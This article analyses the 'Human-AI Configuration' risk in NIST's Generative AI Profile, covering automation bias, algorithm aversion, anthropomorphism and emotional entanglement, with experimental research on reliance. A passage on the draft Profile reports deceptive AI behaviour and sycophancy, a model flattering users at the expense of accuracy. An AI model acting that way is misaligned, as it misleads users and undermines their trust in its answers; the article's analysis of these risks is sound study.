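# Human-AI configuration risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile: automation bias, anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement

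## What does NIST mean by "human-AI configuration"?

Human-AI configuration is the arrangement of roles and interaction between a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It includes who decides, who checks, what the person sees of the system's work and how the person interprets it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "Human-AI Configuration" as one of twelve risks that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) either creates or makes worse. The list appears in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), usually called "the Profile", and also includes help with chemical weapons, leaks of private data and breaches of copyright.

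Most of those risks come from a system's output or from what someone does with that output. Human-AI Configuration covers what happens to the user, who may trust a system too much or too little, see it as something like a person, or become emotionally attached to it.

### NIST, the AI RMF and the Profile

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tools and standards. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed it to give advice on AI, but it has no power to punish a company that ignores that advice. In response, NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, or AI RMF, in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. The AI RMF is voluntary and is for any organisation, in any sector, that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI.

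The working part of the AI RMF consists of four functions, illustrated here by a bank that wants to put a chatbot on its customer helpline. Under Govern, the bank writes its policies, decides how much risk it will bear and names the people who answer for the system. Under Map, it establishes who will use the chatbot, for what, and what could go wrong for them. Under Measure, it tests the chatbot before launch and keeps tracking it afterwards, with numbers where it has them and qualitative methods where it does not. Under Manage, it ranks the risks it has found, decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and keeps a way of switching the chatbot off. Govern also applies throughout the other three functions. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories with labels such as Govern 3.2. NIST states explicitly that these are not a checklist, and an organisation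 may choose the ones that suit its needs and resources.

A NIST "profile" applies the four functions to a particular setting or technology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a profile on generative AI, which NIST published on 26 July 2024. It is also voluntary, and contains the list of risks and a long set of suggested actions, each numbered and tagged with the risks it addresses. NIST included only risks that already had some empirical evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Human-AI Configuration was therefore listed as a risk that had already been studied, so it is fair to check NIST's claims against that research.

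### Appendix C: who decides and who oversees

NIST first used the phrase in the AI RMF, which predates the Profile. In subcategory Govern 3.2, NIST asks organisations to define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for "human-AI configurations" and for the oversight of AI systems. It also lists these configurations among the things organisations should track under Measure. NIST discusses them most fully in Appendix C, which has two pages on human-AI interaction for organisations that run AI in "operational settings".

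NIST writes that configurations "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual". A system may make a decision by itself, defer to a human expert, or give an additional opinion to a person who decides. How much oversight a system needs depends on its job. A model that improves video compression may need none, while other systems may require a human overseer.

Behind the appendix lies a worry about what gets lost when AI systems turn human judgement into numbers. Mathematical models of complex human behaviour can strip away context, and without the context it becomes hard to see how a system affects people. NIST then sets out four issues for further consideration and research:

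- **Roles.** Organisations need to define clearly what people do when they make decisions with AI systems or oversee them.
- **Biases.** The people who design, deploy and use a system bring their own cognitive biases to it, and the organisation adds systemic ones, for instance through who controls decisions. These biases are not always harmful, but an opaque system can make them worse.
- **Varying results.** In some tasks, such as judgements based on perception, a person and an AI system together can reach more biased decisions than either would alone. In a well-organised team the two can also complement each other and do better.
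- **Presentation.** People read the same output or explanation differently, according to their preferences, traits and skills.

At the end of the appendix, NIST calls for more study of how far people have the power and incentive to challenge an AI system's output. It suggests collecting data on how often they overrule the system in practice, and why. These are questions about over-reliance, of the kind an employer would ask about its staff.

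The 2023 framework did include some psychology. NIST warned in its opening chapter that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and that they often see such systems as more objective than humans. But the four issues in Appendix C all concern how well people do their jobs and make decisions with AI, and none concerns a user who is fond of the system.

Some of this text may change because the AI RMF is under revision, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary*. Human-AI configuration is not on that list, but Govern 3.2 sits in a category that begins with the words "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion", so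 the revisers will at least have to rewrite the text around it. Under a September 2026 executive order, federal agencies were also told to write "superintelligence" instead of AI, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), though NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated that month, still lists the framework under its old name.

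### The definition of 2024

In the final version of the Profile, NIST defines Human-AI Configuration as "Arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can lead the person to inappropriately anthropomorphise the system or to experience algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance or emotional entanglement.

In Appendix C, published in 2023, a configuration was something an organisation set up, and the organisation could fix a bad one with clearer roles and more competent overseers. In the 2024 profile, all five outcomes are states or habits of an individual user. The scale from fully autonomous to fully manual has no obvious place for someone who talks to a chatbot at home, because there may be no decision to hand over and there is no supervisor. If anyone sets up that configuration, it is the company that designed the product.

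NIST kept the older sense. One suggested action is to define acceptable-use policies that cover configurations for both chatbots and decision-making tasks, and the Profile leaves Govern 3.2 unchanged. The two senses are a little hard to reconcile, as a footnote shows. There NIST offers one possible grouping of the twelve risks, into technical faults, human misuse and harms to society at large, and puts Human-AI Configuration under misuse, alongside weapons information and abusive imagery. But someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot, or grows attached to one that its makers designed to be likeable, is hardly misusing it in the same sense as someone who asks it for help with a nerve agent. NIST adds that some risks cut across the groups. In the main text, it also recognises "interactions between a human and an AI system" as a separate source of risk, which fits the category far better.

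### The five outcomes

**Automation bias** is excessive deference to an automated system's output. For example, a driver might follow satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign, or an office worker who has read a contract correctly might change her notes to match a chatbot's conflicting summary. In both cases, the person disregards better information they already have.

**Over-reliance** means acting on AI output more than its reliability in a given case warrants. A student who submits a chatbot's references without looking any of them up over-relies on it, even if he does so only because he is short of time. The same chatbot may be dependable enough for correcting his grammar. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but haste and ignorance can also cause it.

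**Algorithmic aversion**, which researchers more often call algorithm aversion, is the opposite error: a person rejects useful output because a machine produced it. For example, a translator might discard a sound machine draft without reading it and start from scratch. If she had read the draft and found it poor, rejecting it would have been good judgement. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A campaign that only makes users more suspicious, or only makes them more trusting, can therefore reduce one error while increasing the other.

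**Anthropomorphism** means attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human. A user who believes that a chatbot will be hurt if she closes the window is anthropomorphising it. Plenty of people say "thank you" to a chatbot without any such belief, which may be why NIST included the word "inappropriately" in its definition. NIST does not explain how to tell when anthropomorphism is inappropriate.

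**Emotional entanglement** is NIST's own term, but the Profile does not define it. From the context, it refers to emotional bonds between users and generative AI systems. For example, a man might tell a chatbot about his day every evening and miss it when he is travelling. Emotional dependence is narrower and more serious: the user is so attached that he or she struggles to do without the system or neglects other relationships. NIST's term seems broad enough to cover both, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

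### Section 2.7, claim by claim

NIST explains the category in section 2.7 of the Profile, in about 160 words. It notes that people bring their own expertise to an AI system but may not know in detail how the system works. As a result, it claims, human experts may be "unnecessarily" averse to generative AI and so deprive themselves or others of its benefits. The harm here is a missed benefit, and it can fall on someone who never used the system, such as the patient of a doctor who refuses to consult it. NIST makes this claim only about experts, but the cause it gives, a lack of knowledge about AI, seems to apply to laypeople at least as much.

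NIST also describes the opposite risk. Because the technology is complex and increasingly reliable, people may over time come to rely on it too much, or may rate its content above that of other sources without good reason. A more reliable system can bring more danger if its users stop checking it. Suppose a tool gets one answer in ten wrong, and a user who has learned this checks every answer and catches every mistake. The developer then cuts the error rate to one in a hundred, and the user, after seeing no mistakes for weeks, stops checking. Now one in a hundred of the answers she acts on is wrong, where before none were. She also saves a lot of time, which may or may not justify the added errors. Whether real users behave like this is an empirical question, and NIST gives no threshold at which checking stops being worth the effort.

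NIST calls all this "an example of automation bias", although its own definition of the category lists automation bias and over-reliance as separate outcomes. It also groups a behaviour, over-relying on AI, with an opinion, thinking too highly of what AI produces. A reader can overrate a chatbot's prose without acting on it, so an experiment that measures how people rate AI text does not by itself show that they over-rely on AI.

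Automation bias can worsen other risks. NIST names confabulation (false output that a system states with confidence), bias, and homogenisation (outputs that are too uniform). A false statement usually does little damage until somebody believes it. Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Systems can also invent reasoning or citations to support an answer, which may make readers trust it more when they should trust it less. Bias can do harm when an organisation assumes that a system works equally well for everyone. If the system works less well in some languages or dialects, their speakers can end up worse off than with no system at all. The link between automation bias and these other risks is probably the most useful idea in section 2.7, because it gives even a developer who cares only about accuracy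 a reason to study users.

NIST covers emotional entanglement in one twenty-word sentence, writing that there "may also be concerns" about it and that it "could lead to negative psychological impacts". The agency does not specify which impacts, in which people, after how much use or with what kind of product. The sentence covers both companion chatbots, which are built for a continuing personal relationship, and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. It is hard to think of a finding that would refute a claim this hedged and general.

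Section 2.7 contains nothing on anthropomorphism, the first outcome in the definition, though NIST mentions it elsewhere in the Profile. In a footnote, NIST reports some commenters' view that the word "hallucination" anthropomorphises the technology. Under confabulation, it warns that a language model could falsely claim to be human or have human traits, and so deceive the person talking to it. One suggested action lists anthropomorphism, with aversion and entanglement, among the psychological impacts to consider when an organisation sorts its systems into risk tiers. NIST does not explain in any of these passages what harm follows when a user knows that a chatbot is a machine but treats it as a person anyway.

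## Why did NIST make it a risk category of its own?

The Profile defines Human-AI Configuration, describes it and tags suggested actions with it, but never explains why users' habits and attachments are a separate category from risks such as confabulation or data leaks. NIST could have relied on the AI RMF, which already dealt with human-AI configurations in Govern 3.2 and Appendix C, or treated over-reliance as one more reason to worry about false output.

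### A reconstruction of the argument

The Profile contains the premises of an argument for a separate category, but NIST never connects them, so the argument here is a reconstruction. Early in the document, NIST separates risks that "result from interactions between a human and an AI system" from those that come from the model or from human behaviour. It also says that risks in the model may need different measures from risks in a particular use. Section 2.7 adds that automation bias can make confabulation and bias worse. If all this is right, the harm from a model's errors depends partly on what people do with its answers. An organisation that tests only the model will misjudge that harm and overlook remedies that don't involve changing the model.

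Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, to each of three users. Ana checks every answer and spots 70% of the errors, so she acts on 30 wrong answers. Ben spots errors at the same rate but checks only a fifth of the answers. He catches 14 of the roughly 20 errors in that fifth and acts on the other 86. Carla distrusts machines and discards 40% of the answers unread, so she loses 360 correct ones. If she accepts the rest without checking, she also acts on 60 wrong ones.

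| User | Wrong answers acted on | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ana checks everything | 30 | 0 |
| Ben checks a fifth | 86 | 0 |
| Carla discards 40% and accepts the rest | 60 | 360 |

For Ana and Ben, the number of wrong answers acted on is N × e × (1 − c × d), where N is the number of answers, e the model's error rate, c the share of answers the user checks and d the share of errors the user spots when checking. A test of the model measures only e, which is 10% for all three users. The developer would have to cut that rate to about 3.5% to bring Ben down to Ana's 30 by improving the model alone. Ben could also get there by checking every answer, which is five times as many as he checks now. An organisation should count both the wrong answers users act on and the right answers they reject, because Carla acts on fewer wrong answers than Ben but has rejected two-fifths of the right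 ones.

The example assumes that Ana and Ben never reject a correct answer, that all errors are equally serious, and that Ben chooses at random which fifth of the answers to check. A real Ben would probably check the answers that looked odd or mattered most, and would do better than 86 unless the model's errors looked as convincing as its correct answers. Experiments on reliance are needed to show how people actually behave, but the argument for a separate category requires only that c and d vary between users and that an organisation can influence them.

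This arithmetic covers automation bias, over-reliance and aversion, but not emotional entanglement, which does not depend on wrong answers. A person could receive 1,000 accurate, lawful and polite answers from a chatbot and still come to neglect her friends for it. None of the other eleven risks seems to cover her case. The emotional half of the category therefore needs a separate justification, which is that a list of only bad outputs and bad uses would miss a harm that involves neither.

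Naming the risk may also have a practical benefit. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a submission to NIST from a US advocacy group, Garcia (2024) argued that companies will manage copyright risk with little encouragement because the law puts a price on it. He contrasted it with harms that are much harder to price, including "user overreliance on confabulation", and warned that companies could neglect other risks in favour of copyright. His reasoning suits this category, though he was not defending it. A company that does not pay for its users' misplaced trust has little reason to look for it unless it is listed as a risk.

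### An earlier list with the same division

Researchers had separated harms of interaction from harms of output before NIST did. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas. One area covers false or misleading information, and another covers "human-computer interaction harms", which arise when a person converses with a system directly. The paper traced these harms partly to the training objectives of conversational systems and partly to product design decisions. NIST links to the paper in its discussion of false and dangerous output, a few pages before section 2.7, but not in section 2.7 itself.

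The two categories have similar names but overlap only partly. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed three risks of interaction: people who see a system as human-like may over-rely on it or use it unsafely, a system may exploit users' trust to manipulate them or extract private information, and an assistant presented as female, for example, may reinforce stereotypes. NIST's definition omits manipulation and stereotypes but includes algorithm aversion and emotional attachment, which are not on the 2021 list.

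Weidinger and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as a cause of over-reliance. In their account, a user who takes a system for something like a person overestimates what it can do, and so relies on it too much. NIST lists anthropomorphism and over-reliance as two outcomes of a configuration, without saying that one causes the other. Weidinger and colleagues' earlier account is more useful to designers because they can use it to decide where to intervene. It is also easier to refute, since an experimenter could make a chatbot seem less human and see whether over-reliance falls.

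### What NIST cut from the draft

NIST posted a draft of the Profile on 29 April 2024 and lists about eighty comments on it. The category was much broader in that version. According to National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024), which reproduces the draft definitions, it included aversion, automation bias "or" over-reliance, anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement. But it also included three things that are absent from the final definition:

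- misaligned or mis-specified goals, as when a developer rewards a system for something other than what people want from it;
- "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems";
- abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing by humans.

The first of these appears in none of the Profile's twelve final definitions. The third remains almost word for word in the general passage on sources of risk, where NIST now distinguishes it from interactions between a human and an AI system. NIST also split automation bias and over-reliance into two items and added "inappropriately" to the item on anthropomorphism.

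The Profile gives no reason for these changes, but two of the public comments supply arguments for them. In *Comments on NIST’s Draft Profile on Generative AI*, submitted by the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) used Human-AI Configuration as their example of a risk with too many facets. They pointed out that aversion to automation and a model's deceptive capabilities cause different harms and need different remedies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, asked NIST in *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) to move goals and deception into a new category called Misalignment. It argued that such risks can arise without any human interaction. For what remained, MIRI proposed "Algorithmic aversion, automation bias or over-reliance, inappropriate anthropomorphism,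 emotional entanglement".

That is very close to the final definition, including the qualifier on anthropomorphism, but it does not show that MIRI's comment caused the change. NIST did not create the Misalignment category, which was MIRI's main request, and other commenters may have proposed similar wording. The list of outcomes was also older than the draft. NIST (2024) explained in its notice inviting comments that the draft drew on answers to a request for information published in December 2023. One respondent, Le, had already named algorithmic aversion, anthropomorphization, automation complacency and emotional entanglement among the risks that an organisation's policies should address. NIST later made "emotional entanglement" an official term.

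The cut made the category more coherent. The risks in the draft category had little in common except that they involved a human and an AI system, as nearly every AI risk does. The reconstructed argument fits the final version but not the draft, because a system with badly specified goals can do damage whatever its users believe about it.

But the final definition may also have dropped something useful. The draft traced deceptive behaviour to "programming or anticipated human validation", which comes close to describing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. MIRI gave sycophancy as its example of misalignment. The final definition lists only what happens to the human, so it doesn't cover sycophancy, which is a behaviour of the model. It therefore doesn't prompt organisations to look for sycophancy, although a chatbot that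 flatters its user could plausibly encourage both over-reliance and attachment.

### The four sources behind section 2.7

NIST limits the Profile to risks with existing empirical evidence. Section 2.7 links to four papers, which seem to follow the order of its claims about algorithmic aversion, overrating of AI content, automation bias and emotional entanglement. The papers vary a good deal in how well they support those claims.

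The best-known paper on aversion to algorithms is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. They asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. This is good experimental evidence that people sometimes reject a better tool even when their pay depends on the choice.

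It fits NIST's wording less well. NIST writes about "human experts", while the participants were mostly laypeople. NIST also suggests that experts are averse because they lack detailed knowledge of AI systems, but in these experiments aversion grew after people learned that the model made errors. Lack of knowledge is at best one cause among several. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law review article from Harvard, has separate headings for the wish for agency and control, moral or emotional qualms, and belief in unique human skills, among others. Knowing more about how a model works would do little to change the mind of a doctor who thinks a person ought to make the decision. Finally, the tool in 2015 was a statistical formula that produced numbers. A chatbot can explain itself, apologise and try again, which may make people more or less forgiving of its errors.

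NIST links its claim that people "may unjustifiably perceive" AI content as better than content from other sources to a 2023 paper by Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. The paper's title, *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, suggests a bias towards humans, which would not support NIST's claim. In *AI Stigma*, the usability researcher Nielsen describes a study in which professionals and ChatGPT-4 produced advertising content and evaluators rated the AI's work more highly. Telling the evaluators who had made each piece changed their ratings only slightly, in favour of the humans.

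This supports half of NIST's sentence. People did rate the AI's content more highly, but apparently because they preferred the advertisements themselves, and the labels produced a small bias in the opposite direction. The result doesn't show that the preference was unjustified, since the quality of an advertisement depends largely on how well it appeals to its audience. The result might be different for legal or medical text, where a pleasant style can hide a false statement, but the study covered only advertisements.

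The third link is to *How Do People React to AI Failure?*, which S. Mo Jones-Jang and Yong Jin Park published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in 2023. Their two experiments examined how fair people thought a decision was after an AI system or a human expert had produced a bad result. Participants expected AI to be consistent and judged it more harshly when it fell short, but they were more lenient to the extent that they thought AI had less control over the outcome. Jones-Jang and Park call the expectation of consistency "automation bias". NIST uses the same term for excessive deference to a system, which these experiments did not measure. A person may well follow a system when it is wrong and also blame it after it fails.

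NIST could have cited stronger evidence, because research on automation bias is much older than generative AI. For example, Delegation Risk Framework's *Human Trust Calibration* lists a 1999 study in which Skitka and colleagues found the bias even in decision-makers who had been explicitly warned about the system's limits. The claim therefore meets NIST's evidence rule for automation in general, though not through the paper NIST cited. Whether it also holds for systems that write fluent prose is a separate question.

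On emotional entanglement, NIST links to *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship*, a qualitative study of the companion chatbot Replika by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues. Such a study can show that users form bonds with the product and describe the conflicts that follow, but it can't show how common harm is, or whether the same users would have been better off without the app, which would take a comparison group. Replika's developer also markets it as an "AI Friend", so attachment to it is weak evidence of attachment to a tool for writing emails, which NIST's sentence also covers. In July 2024, the study was better evidence that the bonds exist than that they have "negative psychological impacts", though later studies of attachment have tested the question more directly.

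NIST's hedged wording suggests that it saw the difference in evidence, but a reader who knows the evidence rule will tend to assume that all five outcomes are similarly well supported. Weidinger and colleagues labeled each of their risks "observed" or "anticipated". NIST could have done the same, labeling over-reliance and aversion as observed and the psychological harm of entanglement as anticipated, so that readers could see the difference without following the links.

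### Objections to the category

Murray and colleagues' complaint about the draft still applies to the final version, although NIST removed half of their example. A hospital whose radiologists accept wrong readings from a system can measure the errors, retrain its staff and add a second reader. These measures don't help a widower who talks to a chatbot every night and has stopped answering his daughter's calls. His problem is private distress rather than an error at work, and different professions study and treat the two.

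NIST had some reason to group automation bias with emotional entanglement, because a single product or design decision can cause both. A developer that gives an assistant a warmer voice may change how far people believe it as well as how fond of it they become. Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024), a commentary on the draft, describes how Replika users protested when its developer removed erotic features, and some felt that the company had interfered in a romance. It also predicts that people might use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as a companion, although OpenAI did not intend this. It therefore makes sense to consider the two risks together during design, but they need separate measurements, because readers would learn almost nothing from a single score for "Human-AI Configuration".

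NIST's placement of the category under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)" in footnote 5 is harder to defend. NIST derived this grouping in part from the UK's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Murray and colleagues, who also tried sorting the risks by the people who contribute to them, listed the category under "non-malicious actors". Garcia mentioned it together with confabulation and information integrity as a risk to fundamental aspects of society.

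Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST acknowledges that misuse need not be adversarial. A nurse who asks a general chatbot for a dose is misusing it without meaning any harm. This sense of misuse covers some cases of over-reliance, but it doesn't cover attachment, nor does it cover aversion, where the mistake is not using the system at all. The footnote would have suited the April draft better, since the definition then included misuse. The classification has some practical importance, because an organisation that regards over-reliance as misuse will tend to rely on warnings and terms of service and may not change the design.

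Automation bias also overlaps with confabulation, as Garcia's phrase "user overreliance on confabulation" shows. When a person believes a false answer, that one event falls under two of NIST's risks. Murray and colleagues advised NIST to distinguish risks, which lead to harm directly, from "risk drivers", which only make other risks worse. They did not apply this distinction to automation bias, but automation bias seems to be a risk driver, because deferring to the machine would do little harm if every answer were right. Confabulation is a risk driver by the same reasoning, because a false answer does little harm if nobody believes it. In the formula above, the harm is the product of the error rate and the user's failure to catch errors, and there is no better reason to call one factor the real risk than the other.

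NIST says it named each risk after its outcome, its object or its source. A list built on three principles will count some events twice, and NIST never promised that its categories wouldn't overlap. Listing an event under two risks can be useful when different people control the two factors behind it. If a law firm buys a chatbot, the vendor can lower the error rate, but only the firm can have a second lawyer check every citation. However, each may treat the problem as the other's responsibility. Murray and colleagues had a related concern, and recommended limiting overlaps if organisations use the list to assign each risk an owner.

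Some commenters doubted that generative AI needed its own list of risks. The trade association SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, wanted NIST to sort the risks under the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the AI RMF, such as "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". It placed Human-AI Configuration under two of them, explainability and fairness. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, asked NIST to treat generative AI risks as extensions of general AI risks (EPIC, 2024). Both had a point, since automation bias and algorithm aversion are older than chatbots. But NIST set out to cover risks that generative AI makes worse as well as new ones. SIIA's two headings are also too narrow, because a user may understand how a companion chatbot works and still be unable to give it up. In the final Profile, NIST linked the category to six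 of the seven characteristics, all except "secure and resilient", and a risk linked to so many is easy to overlook without its own entry.

### A subject that NIST did not think ready for standards

On the day it released the draft Profile, NIST also released AI 100-5, a draft plan for international AI standards that sorted possible subjects by how ready they were. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, seven subjects, including security and testing, were urgent and ready for standards. Five more, such as the energy consumption of AI models, needed further scientific work. Human-AI configuration and techniques for making AI systems interpretable and explainable were the only subjects in the last group, which required "significant foundational work". Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* noted that NIST invited comments on these priorities.

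NIST could treat the subject as an established risk and also as one that still lacked its foundations, because it takes less evidence to show that a problem exists than to agree on how to measure it. A standard for over-reliance would have to specify whom to test, on which tasks, after how many weeks of use and against what level of acceptable error. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answers, so the c and d of the formula can at least be measured. At work, often nobody knows which answers were wrong, and there is no agreed unit for measuring emotional entanglement. NIST has studied how to measure users' trust in AI, and it describes that trust as an influential predictor of how operators behave. But trust is an attitude, and a user who reports little of it may still follow the system's advice when she is in a hurry.

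## When do people rely on generative AI too much, or too little?

Psychologists who studied pilots and plant operators described gaps between trust and behaviour decades before chatbots existed. Their work explains much of what experimenters now find with language models.

### Lessons from cockpits and control rooms

A reliable machine leaves its supervisor with very little to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings does not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, although they need those skills most when the automation fails. And engineers often automate a decision because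 a computer makes it better than a person does, so the person has no good standard for checking the computer and is left with what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Later researchers divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking other evidence, or despite contrary evidence. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to list the risks in a contract makes an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous clause the list leaves out. She makes an error of commission if she cites a case the chatbot invented.

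In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared how people performed the same task with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that displayed prompts when they needed to act. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes failed, but that the gauges and the map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

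Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, found that students made these errors even though they underrated the aid. It was right about 94% of the time, and they guessed about 82%. They tended to make more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the task. How much people say they rely on a language model can also differ from how much they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on a system explained only about 18% of the variation in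 how often they followed its advice.

Professional pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and action. In a simulated flight that Aviation Today describes, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They then said in a questionnaire that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

However, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the others. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it did not. A person can therefore show automation bias and still be better off with the machine, as long as the errors it causes are about as serious as the ones it prevents. That may not be true in a real cockpit, where shutting down a healthy engine is much worse than reporting a position late.

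### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Counting how often people follow a system reveals little about their judgement, because they would often have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked people for an answer before they saw the AI's advice and for a second answer afterwards. They then calculated two ratios from the cases where the advice contradicted the first answer:

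- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. A low score means under-reliance.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a person kept their own answer, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. A low score means over-reliance.

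Suppose a pharmacist uses a chatbot to check her answers about drug interactions. In 100 cases her first answer is wrong and the chatbot's is right, and in another 50 it is the other way round.

| | She was wrong, chatbot right | She was right, chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 50 |
| Switched to the chatbot's answer | 80 | 30 |
| Kept her own answer | 20 | 20 |
| Score | 80/100 = 0.8 (AI reliance) | 20/50 = 0.4 (self-reliance) |

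Someone with perfect judgement would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the chatbot scores 1 and 0, and someone who never does scores 0 and 1. The pharmacist switches 80% of the time when the chatbot is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so she can tell the difference to some extent but usually follows it either way. She corrects 80 mistakes and makes 30 new ones. If her employer looked only at her total score, it would see a net gain of 50 correct answers and have no reason to ask about the 30 new mistakes.

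Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without explanations of the advice, participants scored 0.30 for AI reliance and 0.72 for self-reliance, which the paper interprets as severe under-reliance. But they switched in 30% of cases when the advice was right and in 28% when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. The experimenters had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half of the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Participants therefore lost nothing on average by ignoring it. The same scores would be a serious failing if the AI were right 90% of the time.

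The two measures also require a first answer from the user. Many people ask a chatbot before forming a view of their own, so nobody can work out what they would have thought without it.

### What does fluent text add?

The students in the simulator could look at a gauge, but a chatbot's user often has only the chatbot's words to go on, which may sound equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong.

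Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from an answer's wording whether it is correct. They showed 301 US residents answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these ratings with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users do not normally see. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

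Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can therefore make a chatbot more persuasive simply by letting it write more, which isn't possible with an alarm or a gauge. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people similarly believed long, plausible explanations without looking closely at whether they were accurate or consistent.

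Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants knew little about the subjects, and the experimenters told those with short-answer questions not to look anything up. A specialist with a search engine would probably do better. The models tested are also old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commercially available models still, on average, express more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and that the gap is largest on hard tasks. On those tasks, users are least able to notice an error without help.

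Fluent language may account for some of people's over-reliance, but how much is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would show the same errors to some people in confident prose and to others as bare answers, then compare their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues came close by comparing long and short explanations, but they measured what people believed about the model rather than whether they gave up their own correct answers.

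### Doctors who receive faulty advice

The most direct test of over-reliance on a language model took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult GPT-4o's ordinary recommendations, while the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Use was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

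Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group given faulty advice scored an average of about 28 points lower on the other three.

This is good evidence that training and freedom of choice do not prevent errors of commission. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the faulty advice did, because no group worked without AI. Some of the gap may be due to the AI helping the first group, and the scores do not show how many doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis. An error rate of one in two cases is also far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept. But so many errors should have made the doctors more suspicious, and rarer errors might get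 past them more easily.

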